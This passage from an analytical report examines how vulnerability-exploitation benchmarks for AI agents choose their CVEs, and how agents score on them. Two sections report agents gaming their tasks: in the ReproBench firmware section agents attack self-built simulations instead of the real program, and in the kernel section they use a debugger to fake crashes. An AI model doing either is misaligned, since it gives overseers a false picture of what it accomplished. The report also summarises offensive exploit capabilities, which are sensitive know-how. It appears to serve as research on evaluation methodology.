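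Given a CVE number, CVE-GENIE downloads the vulnerable source code and collects the description, the patch and any security advisory or PoC. One AI agent condenses this material, another reads the project's files and plans the installation, and a third carries it out. Another agent then writes an exploit and demonstrates it on the running program. A final agent writes a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and prints a set phrase only if the flaw was triggered. For a missing permission check in Lunary, a developer platform that also appears in BountyBench, the verifier added a dataset to the database, ran the exploit and checked that the dataset had been deleted.

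Separate "critic" agents review the installation, the exploit and the verifier, partly because the working agents took shortcuts, such as building mock programs or installing the latest version instead of the vulnerable one. Ullah and colleagues tested the design on 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced consistently. Without the critics, the system reproduced only eight of them, and a single agent with all the tools reproduced none.

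As with CVE-Factory, a reproduction only needs to trigger the flaw, so a crash can be enough. In one example, the exploit crashes a SQL parsing library by feeding it deeply nested brackets.

#### Which CVEs entered the pool

The 841 CVEs date from June 2024 to May 2025 and cover 440 projects. Ullah and colleagues describe them as all the CVEs from that period with publicly available source code, but the filter must have been much narrower. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) counts 39,080 CVEs for almost exactly the same period. The 841 are only about 2% of that total, and open-source software accounts for a far larger share of CVEs. CVE-GENIE looks for source code through GitHub links in the CVE record, and the researchers kept only CVEs with a public patch in the NVD. These conditions probably excluded many projects that keep their code elsewhere, including the Linux kernel.

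Web bug classes are not especially common in the pool compared with CVEs overall. Cross-site scripting accounts for 142 of the pool's 841 CVEs, or 17%, the same share as in the whole CVE list for 2025. SQL injection is much rarer in the pool, at 2.5% against 8.6%, and so is cross-site request forgery. The researchers put memory flaws at 3% of the pool, compared with roughly 9% of all CVEs and 21% of the records in CISA's catalogue. By type of software, though, web applications are easily the largest group.

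#### Which CVEs came out

| Project type | Tried | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application or backend | 383 | 171 | 45% |
| Library or framework | 224 | 163 | 73% |
| AI or machine learning platform | 38 | 22 | 58% |
| Command-line tool | 37 | 18 | 49% |
| Desktop application | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Cloud application | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Operating system or runtime | 31 | 15 | 48% |
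| Embedded or networking software | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Blockchain or financial software | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Security tool | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Mobile application | 7 | 2 | 29% |

(The rows add up to 839 attempts, two fewer than the total in the paper.)

Web applications made up 46% of the CVEs that CVE-GENIE tried but only 40% of those it reproduced. Libraries rose from 27% to 38%, while desktop software fell from 4% to just over 1%. A library is often easy to set up because a package manager can install the vulnerable version with one command, and the exploit can then call the faulty function directly.

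The high success rate for libraries explains the whole decline in the web share. Among CVEs outside libraries, CVE-GENIE reproduced 45% of those in web applications and 41% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Reproduction favoured libraries and removed most of the desktop and blockchain software, but it didn't select against web applications as such.

The results by bug class don't show an advantage for web flaws either. CVE-GENIE reproduced 65 of 142 cross-site scripting flaws (46%), 16 of 37 path traversals (43%) and 11 of 21 SQL injections (52%), all near or below the overall rate of 51%. The kind of project seems to matter more than the bug class. CVE-GENIE reproduced 21 of 33 cross-site scripting flaws in libraries, 44 of 99 in web applications and none of seven in desktop software.

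CVE-GENIE reproduced 3 of 10 use-after-free flaws and 8 of 13 heap-based buffer overflows, a kind of out-of-bounds write. Ullah and colleagues write that it struggles with both classes in desktop, blockchain and mobile software. The combined rate, 11 of 23, is close to the average, so it gives no reason to think that memory flaws as a whole were harder to reproduce, although 23 cases are too few to be sure.

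In this study, the skew toward web software came from the rules on scope and source code, and the reproduction step did not add to it. The shortage of memory flaws also began with the choice of pool. Reproducing more of the same 841 CVEs would bring the test set little closer to CISA's catalogue. A team that wanted a closer match would have to start with different CVEs, including some in proprietary products, which CVE-GENIE can handle only if someone supplies the source code.

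It is unclear how far this applies to other benchmarks, because CVE-GENIE had handicaps with web applications that a human team would not share. It works only through a command line, whereas many web flaws require clicking through pages in a browser. It also can't read documentation on other sites, so it built none of the CVEs in Discourse, a discussion platform whose instructions only link to an external guide. Limits of $5 and 45 minutes per CVE ended many other attempts. People rebuilding the same CVEs by hand might therefore fail on fewer web flaws, in which case reproduction could increase the share of web CVEs. TAILOR's results on web CVEs are weak evidence for this.

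CVE-GENIE also ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which date from 2025 and are well behind current models. A newer model would probably reproduce more of the CVEs in the pool, and the pattern across project types could change.

Reproduction can also skew a test set by concentrating it on a few projects. Lunary accounts for 35 of the 428 reproduced CVEs, and WeGIA, a PHP application, for another 17. An agent familiar with these two programs would have an advantage on 12% of the set.

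### Collections built from fuzzing

Test sets built by fuzzing, the kind of testing OSS-Fuzz does, lean toward memory bugs instead. Ullah and colleagues describe ARVO as limited to memory corruption in C and C++ programs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, note that CyberGym, a benchmark derived from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, also consists mostly of memory-corruption bugs. An agent passes a CyberGym task if its input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. Combining such a set with CVE-Bench would add the missing memory bugs but still leave out closed-source firewalls and operating systems.

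## Which vulnerabilities have public exploits, and why are they the ones that get tested?

By the broadest counts, about a fifth of CVEs have a public proof of concept or exploit, with higher rates for some simple web flaws such as SQL injection. Benchmark builders often pick from that fifth because a published attack saves them much of the work of reproducing a flaw. A test set can therefore fill up, even if nobody intended it, with easy bugs whose exploits are already public.

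### How many CVEs have a public exploit?

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases, including GitHub, the public archive Exploit-DB and the attack toolkit Metasploit. They found at least one PoC for 49,667 (21.1%) of the 234,982 CVEs published by July 2024. Metasploit supplied only 2,101 of the reports, fewer than one for every hundred CVEs.

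The 21.1% figure could be too low or too high. Fewer than one report in five named a CVE, so the researchers may have missed many matches. They also had to leave out sites that had closed or barred automated collection, including the WordPress specialist WPScan. But more than a third of the reports came from Red Hat's bug tracker, and some of those may be ordinary bug tickets. Only 58% of all the reports gave steps for triggering the flaw.

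A newer count gives a similar share. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, which is 22% of the about 48,000 that Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) reports for that year. But VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

Other ways of counting give very different results. Robin The (2026), in *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, looked only for GitHub repositories that refer to a CVE and found them for between 1.8% and 4.1% of each year's CVEs from 2016 to 2024. Ullah and colleagues report that about 51% of the 841 CVEs they gave to CVE-GENIE had a PoC in the advisory. Advisories often describe an attack that never reaches an exploit database, which probably explains much of the difference.

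### Which bug classes have the most?

The table compares the 13-database count with CVE-GENIE's pool. Dang and colleagues published figures for only the five highest and five lowest of 25 common bug classes. Cross-site scripting is in neither group, so it must rank between them.

| Bug class | CVEs with a PoC, all years to July 2024 | CVEs with a PoC, CVE-GENIE's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 43.8% | 8 of 19 |
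| SQL injection | 38.7% | 15 of 21 |
| Path traversal | 32.8% | 22 of 37 |
| Use after free | 28.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% to 28% | 94 of 142 |
| Incorrect authorization | 14.2% | 6 of 15 |
| Improper privilege management | 13.3% | 8 of 13 |

In CVE-GENIE's pool, web flaws are much better documented than memory flaws. There is a PoC for 131 of the 200 cross-site scripting, SQL injection and path traversal cases, compared with 4 of the 23 use-after-free and heap-based buffer overflow cases.

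The larger count doesn't show such a clear divide. Use after free (28.1%) and the general category of buffer overflow (27.8%) are both above average in it. One reason may be that the databases include the bug tracker of Chromium, the project behind Google Chrome. Another is that many PoCs for memory flaws are just crashes found by fuzzing, so a high rate of PoCs doesn't imply a high rate of full attacks.

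Command injection has one of the lowest rates, 10.7%, which is harder to explain because an attack can be very short. Dang and colleagues suggest that code injection is easier because only the features of the injected language limit the attacker, but that seems unlikely to explain the fourfold difference between their rates.

Severe flaws are also more likely to have a PoC. Among CVEs with a CVSS 3.1 score, the share with a PoC rises from 4.1% for low severity to 13.9% for critical. All the rates are below 21.1%, presumably because CVSS 3.1 scores belong mostly to recent CVEs, which have fewer PoCs in the databases. A benchmark limited to critical flaws will tend to contain more flaws with PoCs for this reason alone.

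People who post exploits on GitHub seem to prefer attacks that take over a machine. Cross-site scripting accounts for 834 of the roughly 6,200 valid CVEs that Robin The found on GitHub, or 13%, compared with 17% of all CVEs in 2025. Operating-system command injection accounts for 5%, about three times its share of all CVEs in 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a benchmark built from GitHub exploits might resemble CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws more closely than a random sample of CVEs would.

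### Why do some bugs attract exploits?

Some exploits are easy to write. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) compares injection flaws with memory errors and concludes that injection flaws are easier to exploit and do more damage, because the injected input leads directly to running commands or code. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes SQL injection and cross-site scripting as almost always exploitable, whereas the exploitability of buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs depends largely on the surrounding program. Proof-of-concept exploits for SQL injection are also so similar that Dang and colleagues think templates could generate many of them.

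Robin The found that 91% of CVEs with an original GitHub repository have low "attack complexity" in CVSS. CVSS gives that rating to most flaws, so the figure adds little evidence that easy bugs attract exploits without the rate for CVEs that have no repository.

Bug bounty programmes are another source of PoCs, because they usually want evidence that a flaw is real before they pay. One of the 13 databases is Hunter, apparently the bounty site huntr. 28% of its reports explained how to tell that the attack had worked, compared with 0.8% across all the databases. The missing permission check that CVE-GENIE reproduced in Lunary also had a bounty report. Bounties may partly explain why Lunary had more reproduced CVEs than any other project.

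Popular software also draws researchers. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java library, has 408 original repositories on GitHub and more than 4,000 copies. Even a WordPress plugin with few users may get expert attention because WordPress itself is popular. VulnCheck names Wordfence and WPScan, along with Patchstack, among the companies that assign CVE numbers to plugins.

Difficult bugs can also attract public exploits if they are famous. BlueKeep, a memory corruption flaw in Windows, has 129 original repositories. Most benchmarks would still omit it because they leave out Windows.

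### How ease and publication reinforce each other

The ease of a bug and the existence of a public exploit both affect whether a CVE gets into a benchmark and whether an agent solves it. The main effects are:

- **Easy bug → public exploit.** Researchers need less time to write the attack.
- **Easy bug → benchmark task.** Builders can trigger the flaw and check the result with less work.
- **Easy bug → solved by an agent.** The attack takes fewer or simpler steps.
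- **Public exploit → benchmark task.** Builders can copy the attack instead of working it out.
- **Public exploit → solved by an agent.** The agent may have seen the attack in training or may find it by searching.

There is some evidence that published exploits are useful in training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on cleaned-up data that included exploits from Exploit-DB, and the quality of its exploits, as graded by another language model, rose by more than 42.5%. The result doesn't show whether the small model recalled particular exploits or learned to write better ones.

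To see how the effects combine, suppose there are 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and 60 of the easy bugs but only 20 of the hard ones have a public exploit. Benchmark builders try to reproduce them all.

| Type of bug | Number | Builders' success rate | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with public exploit | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Easy, without | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Hard, with public exploit | 20 | 60% | 12 |
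| Hard, without | 80 | 20% | 16 |

Easy bugs were half of the original set but are 75% of the benchmark. The share with a public exploit has risen from 40% to 58%.

Suppose an agent has never seen any of the exploits and solves 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones. It would solve 69% of the benchmark tasks that have a public exploit and 60% of those that don't. The 9-point gap comes entirely from the larger share of easy bugs among those with exploits, so a gap like this does not by itself show recall.

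In the original 200 bugs, the same agent would have shown a gap of 25 points. The gap is smaller in the benchmark because most of the hard bugs without exploits dropped out, so those that remain are unusually easy. Comparing a benchmark's tasks with and without public exploits can therefore overstate or understate the gap.

### Does a PoC make a CVE easier to reproduce?

Across the 25 most common bug classes in Ullah and colleagues' pool, CVE-GENIE succeeded on 178 of 319 CVEs with a PoC (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%). The gap is about 14 points when CVEs are compared only with others of the same class, so the difference doesn't come from the mix of bug classes. TAILOR, the other automated system with figures on this, had a gap of 11 points.

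The effect varies a lot by class, though many of the groups are small.

| Bug class | Reproduced with a PoC | Reproduced without |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 43 of 94 (46%) | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| SQL injection | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Path traversal | 11 of 22 (50%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Information exposure | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 6 of 13 (46%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
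| Improper authentication | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Code injection | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

Only the difference for information exposure is too large to attribute to chance. These flaws let people see data they shouldn't, and they can be almost anywhere in a program, so a PoC may help by showing where to look. An attack on a scripting or SQL injection flaw usually follows a familiar pattern, so an agent may need little help once it knows which page or input is vulnerable. But only six SQL injections lacked a PoC, far too few to show that a PoC makes no difference.

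The success rates for cross-site scripting are equal partly because libraries, which are easier to set up, made up a larger share of the flaws without a PoC. In web applications, CVE-GENIE reproduced 34 of the 71 scripting flaws that had a PoC (48%) and 10 of the 28 that did not (36%). In libraries, it reproduced 9 of 15 with a PoC (60%) and 12 of 18 without one (67%). A PoC may therefore help with scripting flaws in web applications, although a 12-point gap in a group this small could be chance.

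#### A conflict in the CVE-GENIE figures

One statement in the CVE-GENIE paper seems to contradict these results. Ullah and colleagues write that 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs (54%) had no PoC. Only 49% of the pool lacked one, so this would mean that CVE-GENIE reproduced a larger share of the CVEs without a PoC (about 56%) than of those with one (46%).

The statement is very hard to reconcile with the figures by class. If it were correct and each CVE belonged to one class, CVE-GENIE would have reproduced about 81% of the CVEs without a PoC in the less common classes, but only 17% of those with one. It is much more likely that the paper's text swaps the two groups, and that 231 of the reproduced CVEs had a PoC and 197 (46%) did not. The overall success rates would then be about 54% with a PoC and 48% without.

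On that reading, the reproduction step only slightly favoured CVEs with a PoC, which made up 51% of the pool and 54% of the reproduced set. The rules that builders set beforehand, such as accepting only CVEs with a public PoC, can have a much larger effect.

#### Removing the PoC on purpose

Ullah and colleagues also tested CVE-GENIE on 15 CVEs that it could reproduce consistently with full information. It reproduced 11 when they removed the advisories (including any PoC), 10 when they removed only the patch, and 9 when they left only the CVE description. They attribute most of the failures without advisories to setting up the software and verifying the result, rather than to writing the exploit.

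Fifteen CVEs are too few to show whether the PoC or the patch helps more, and these were all already easy for the system. But the experiment suggests that a patch can partly replace a PoC. The developers of the SQL parsing library that crashes on nested brackets had included a test for the flaw in their patch. Without the advisory, CVE-GENIE used that test to write nearly the same exploit. The study covered only CVEs with a public patch, so its "no PoC" group probably contains other cases where the patch reveals the attack. The comparison may therefore understate the value of published attack details.

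#### People following published PoCs

Dang and colleagues had ten people with at least three years of security experience try to reproduce 150 randomly chosen CVEs with PoCs. Using only the PoC reports, they reproduced 42 (28%). They then combined reports from several sources, debugged the code and asked ChatGPT to fill in missing details, which brought the total to 118 (79%).

PoCs that contained code were much more useful than those that described steps or supplied an input to type in. Of the 83 CVEs with code, the participants reproduced 34 immediately and ultimately failed on four. Of the 67 without code, they reproduced eight immediately and ultimately failed on 28. The CVEs without code also took longer, averaging 5.5 hours compared with 3, excluding software setup. The researchers think people who write such reports often assume that readers already know the program. For example, one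 report gave the malicious input but not where to send it. A short web attack may therefore be hard to reproduce from its report even if it is easy to carry out.

Some proof-of-concept exploits came with a ready-made container. The container helps a benchmark team even more than the exploit code does, since setting up the vulnerable software was the main cause of the remaining failures.

### Why "has a public exploit" is a noisy label

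A search for a CVE number on GitHub often turns up a repository with no exploit in it. VulnCheck's researchers review repositories by hand before adding them to the company's exploit database. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the researchers used to accept about 51% of new GitHub exploits but have accepted only about 45% in 2026.

Reviewers most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit code. It may be an empty placeholder, an AI-generated summary or a script that only checks whether a system is vulnerable. The next most common reason is fake exploits written by AI, which look plausible but don't work. Reviewers also reject malicious code, links to paid exploits, deliberately unreadable code and copies of other people's repositories. Some of those copies may work, so the acceptance rate understates the share of repositories with a working exploit. *SecurePoC*,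 a study of 20,433 GitHub repositories, found that about 2.5% were probably malicious.

In a manual check, Robin The found a smaller share of repositories without exploit code, 20 of 150. But the sample included only repositories in which GitHub had recognised one of ten common programming languages, which would exclude most text-only ones. The collection also dates from 2024, before much of the AI-generated material appeared.

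Some repositories have the wrong CVE number. Robin The examined 70 copied repositories whose owners had changed the number, and in 24 of them the new number was invalid or belonged to an unrelated flaw. In one group, several people had renamed copies of an exploit for CVE-2017-10271 to CVE-2017-10272 without changing the code.

These errors matter most for obscure CVEs. A famous flaw with 50 repositories still has a public exploit even if half of them are worthless, but a little-known plugin flaw whose only repository is fake is wrongly labeled as having one. About half of the CVEs with a PoC in the 13 databases had only one PoC.

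A CVE without a public exploit may still have a private one. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the CVEs used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Those CVEs belong in any target population based on real attacks, but a benchmark builder who requires a public PoC would leave them out.

Whether a CVE counts as having a public exploit can also change over time. Among GitHub repositories for a single CVE, about 39% appeared within 30 days of the CVE's publication and about a quarter after more than a year. Owners deleted other repositories or made them private. Benchmarks can also cause this change. Ullah and colleagues released their exploits for all 428 CVEs they reproduced, so even those without a public exploit before the study now have one.

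## How do agents do on the vulnerabilities these benchmarks leave out?

Recent agents can exploit some vulnerabilities in browsers, Windows and the Linux kernel, all of which CVE-Bench leaves out. They have done much worse on device firmware, mostly because they couldn't get a copy of the device's software running. Most benchmarks provide software that is already running. It therefore helps to distinguish between setting up the vulnerable software, triggering the flaw, and turning the flaw into a full attack, but few experiments test all three.

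### Firmware flaws, starting from a CVE number

*ReproBench* gives the agent only a CVE number and internet access. The agent must find out what the flaw is, download the right firmware, unpack it, identify the faulty program inside, get that program running on another machine, and then trigger the flaw. A language model grades each run and gives no credit for the last two steps unless the agent used the real program.

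The 30 flaws are mostly in routers. Ten are buffer overflows, ten are command injections and ten are authentication bypasses, which let an attacker in without logging in. Five models tried each flaw three times, for 450 runs in total. Only eight of the 150 model-flaw pairings (5.3%) ended in success, and those eight involve five different flaws.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent attacked a simulation instead of the real program | 204 |
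| Agent couldn't get the real program running | 93 |
| Agent didn't obtain the right firmware | 75 |
| Agent didn't unpack the firmware correctly | 36 |
| Test environment failed | 15 |
| Agent triggered the real flaw | 16 |
| Other | 11 |

(The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others from 450.)

In the 204 simulated runs (45.3%), the agent typically wrote a small program with the same kind of flaw and attacked that. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of the 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and built a fake server without checking. In the other run, it looked on Xiaomi's download server and found the firmware.

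Hardly any of these are failures to exploit. The agents got the real program running properly in 11 of the 150 pairings, and they triggered the flaw in eight of those. But these were probably the easier targets, since five of the eight successes were on two devices, a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine and a MikroTik system that also comes as a virtual machine. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether the agents could have exploited the other 25 flaws on a working device.

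Agents didn't necessarily do better on simple flaws, either. Command injections scored lower on average than buffer overflows, 48.9 out of 100 compared with 58.5, and half of the command injection runs went no further than gathering information. The researchers attribute this to agents going straight to a simulation, since a short script can imitate a command injection. A buffer overflow depends on how the real program arranges its memory, which gave agents more reason to look for the firmware.

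The 30 flaws were also unusually well documented. The researchers accepted only flaws with obtainable firmware and enough advisories, proofs of concept or blog posts to check the agents' work against. The agents were good at collecting this information, averaging 13.9 out of 15 points on that task. Their success rate was low even with good documentation, and it would probably have been lower on a sample of obscure firmware flaws.

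### Triggering flaws in the Linux kernel

Agents do much better when the target is already running. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) describes K-REPRO, a system that builds a vulnerable Linux kernel, starts it in a virtual machine and gives the agent the patch that fixed the flaw. The agent can read the source code, run programs in the virtual machine and use a debugger, but it can't search the internet. The agent succeeds if it crashes the kernel from an ordinary program.

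The 100 flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so people had already exploited them. Pu and colleagues started with 116 cases and dropped those that had no fix in the main version of Linux or whose kernel wouldn't start in their virtual machine.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in a single attempt at each, taking an average of 19 minutes and $4. Retrying the failures raised the total to 64, and further attempts added nothing. GPT-5.1 Codex, on a lower reasoning setting, triggered 47. Both models are well behind current ones.

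Race conditions were among the hardest flaws to trigger. The stronger model triggered 7 of the 24 flaws that involved a race (29%) and 49 of the 76 others (64%). Even without a race, it did worse on use-after-free and similar flaws (36 of 60, or 60%) than on out-of-bounds reads and writes (13 of 15, or 87%). This is direct evidence that leaving out flaws that trigger unreliably raises agents' benchmark scores.

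The agent could usually get to the relevant code but couldn't create the conditions for a crash, so most of these failures were not due to set-up. In 29 of its failed runs, the stronger model set a breakpoint, which pauses the kernel at a chosen place in the code, and the kernel reached a breakpoint in all 29. Agents used the debugger to fake a crash in four cases, which Pu and colleagues counted as failures.

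Most of these flaws have public write-ups, but the model didn't seem to rely on them. It triggered 34 of the 58 flaws patched before its training cutoff and 22 of the 42 patched later, a difference that could easily be chance. The patch helped a lot, though. The model succeeded in 6 of 8 cases when the developer's note on the patch explained how to trigger the flaw, and in 6 of 13 when the note didn't mention a triggerable flaw.

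### Turning a crash into an attack

An attacker who can crash a kernel still has much to do before controlling the machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this remaining work on 898 vulnerabilities. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have, and it proves this by retrieving a secret it couldn't otherwise reach. A second agent then checks that the attack used the intended flaw and wasn't copied from a public exploit.

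Each model made one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. The developers' safeguards against misuse were off, and so were standard defences such as randomizing where a program's code and data sit in memory. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on. The table gives the results for the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Same, defences on | GPT-5.5 | Same, defences on |
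|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but both models had nearly the same success rate on V8 as on ordinary programs. The kernel was clearly harder for Mythos Preview, and no other model exploited more than one kernel flaw.

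In one of the V8 successes, GPT-5.4 had no published attack to work from. It started with a crashing input that an automated fuzzer had found in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The input crashed only a special build for developers and produced a harmless error on the normal build. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it and eventually ran its own code, but only with the defences off.

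Agents are much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which only requires causing a crash, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.5 exploited only 14% of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym, which come mainly from CyberGym.

Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because many ExploitGym tasks have no reference exploit and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Agents have exploited 239 of the 898 tasks across all the experiments, so the number that can be exploited is between 239 and 898. The time limit also lowered scores. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks, and in a longer trial Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after two hours.

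#### Newer scores and a changed protocol

Later models score much higher on ExploitGym, but their scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because GPT-5.5's own score differs between the two sets. Its 120 successes originally gave it a score of 13.4%. Neowin reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, plain GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% and the new model scored 39.5%.

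The score nearly doubled without a new model, so the protocol almost certainly changed. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, or counted attacks through any flaw. That last change alone would raise the original result to 23.4%, because GPT-5.5 had retrieved the secret in 210 tasks, 90 of them through a flaw other than the intended one.

The newest ExploitGym score is GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, from November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). No whole number of successes on 898 tasks rounds to 48.5%, so OpenAI may have averaged several attempts or used a different number of tasks. The improvement since GPT-5.5 is probably real, but comparing 48.5% with the original 13.4% would exaggerate it.

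Agents also appear to be improving on very recent flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an internal OpenAI test built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

### Working from patches to Firefox and Windows

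Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on recent security patches, including some for Windows. An N-day is a public vulnerability that some users haven't yet patched. The experiments covered both triggering and exploiting the vulnerabilities, with the target already set up and no internet access.

For Firefox, the researchers used 18 patches to its JavaScript engine. The agent received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a vulnerable and a patched copy of the engine. It didn't get the developers' own test for the flaw, the advisory, or the original bug report. A crash counted only if it happened in the vulnerable copy and not in the patched one. A full exploit also had to read a secret file that JavaScript code can't normally reach.

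For Windows, they used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs. Windows is closed-source, so the agent worked from the compiled programs from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisory. The target was a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows Server. To succeed fully, the agent had to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the system.

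| Target and model | Triggered the flaw | Built a full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine (18), Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox engine (18), Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel (21), Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Windows kernel (21), Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

The two models look fairly similar when a test requires only a crash, but very different when it requires a full exploit. An easy benchmark can therefore hide large differences between models as well as overstate what they can do. When Anthropic published its first results on Mythos Preview, it had found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes a similar point about early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, many of which used benchmarks where scores were close to the maximum.

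The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group, so the 21 flaws weren't just the easiest the researchers could find.

The researchers simplified the task in some ways. They tested the Firefox engine separately from the browser, which has further protections. All the Windows flaws require the attacker to already have an account, and Xiao and colleagues chose that type because a program can check the result automatically. Ease of grading therefore still affected which flaws they included, even in an experiment on closed-source software.

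### Attacking the whole browser

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that used the complete Firefox browser and GLM 5.3, a less capable model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. It reports that the agent exploited all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and the agent used those fixes to find flaws in the current version.

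According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report, the agent received the Firefox version, some simple tools and everything that was public on the release date. The researchers told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable release, and it chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

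Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. That total includes preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The agent had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

A patch alone wasn't enough to attack the most recent versions. Every attack on them also used a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Several of the six successes relied on this same flaw, so the six are not independent. But they show that an agent can combine a recently patched flaw with an unpublished one, which is much harder than reproducing a documented CVE.

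Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 more on them. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded.

### Targets with no flaw specified

Agents have also succeeded without being given a flaw to start from. The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and found attack paths the builders hadn't intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

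The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's safeguards were off. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes on one network show that the model can break into that network reliably, but not that it could break into twelve different ones. The result also isn't a success rate on CVEs, because an intruder can use configuration mistakes and stolen passwords as well as software flaws.

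FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, has a wider range of targets. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges require the agent to discover a new vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none of the "elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was between 14% and 17% on the first three levels. Astra's higher rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human judgements of difficulty don't match what is difficult for an agent.

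OpenAI has also used agents to find new flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one $1.2 million run, its system found, validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) adds that the system identified 1,724 flaws in all and that its attacks included at least ten new techniques. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026), about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, but hundreds were not.

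The system chose its own targets, and nobody knows how many exploitable flaws it missed, so 948 out of 1,724 shouldn't be read as a 55% success rate on kernel flaws. ExploitGym is more useful for estimating a rate because its builders fixed the list of flaws in advance.

### How much of the firmware gap is due to set-up?

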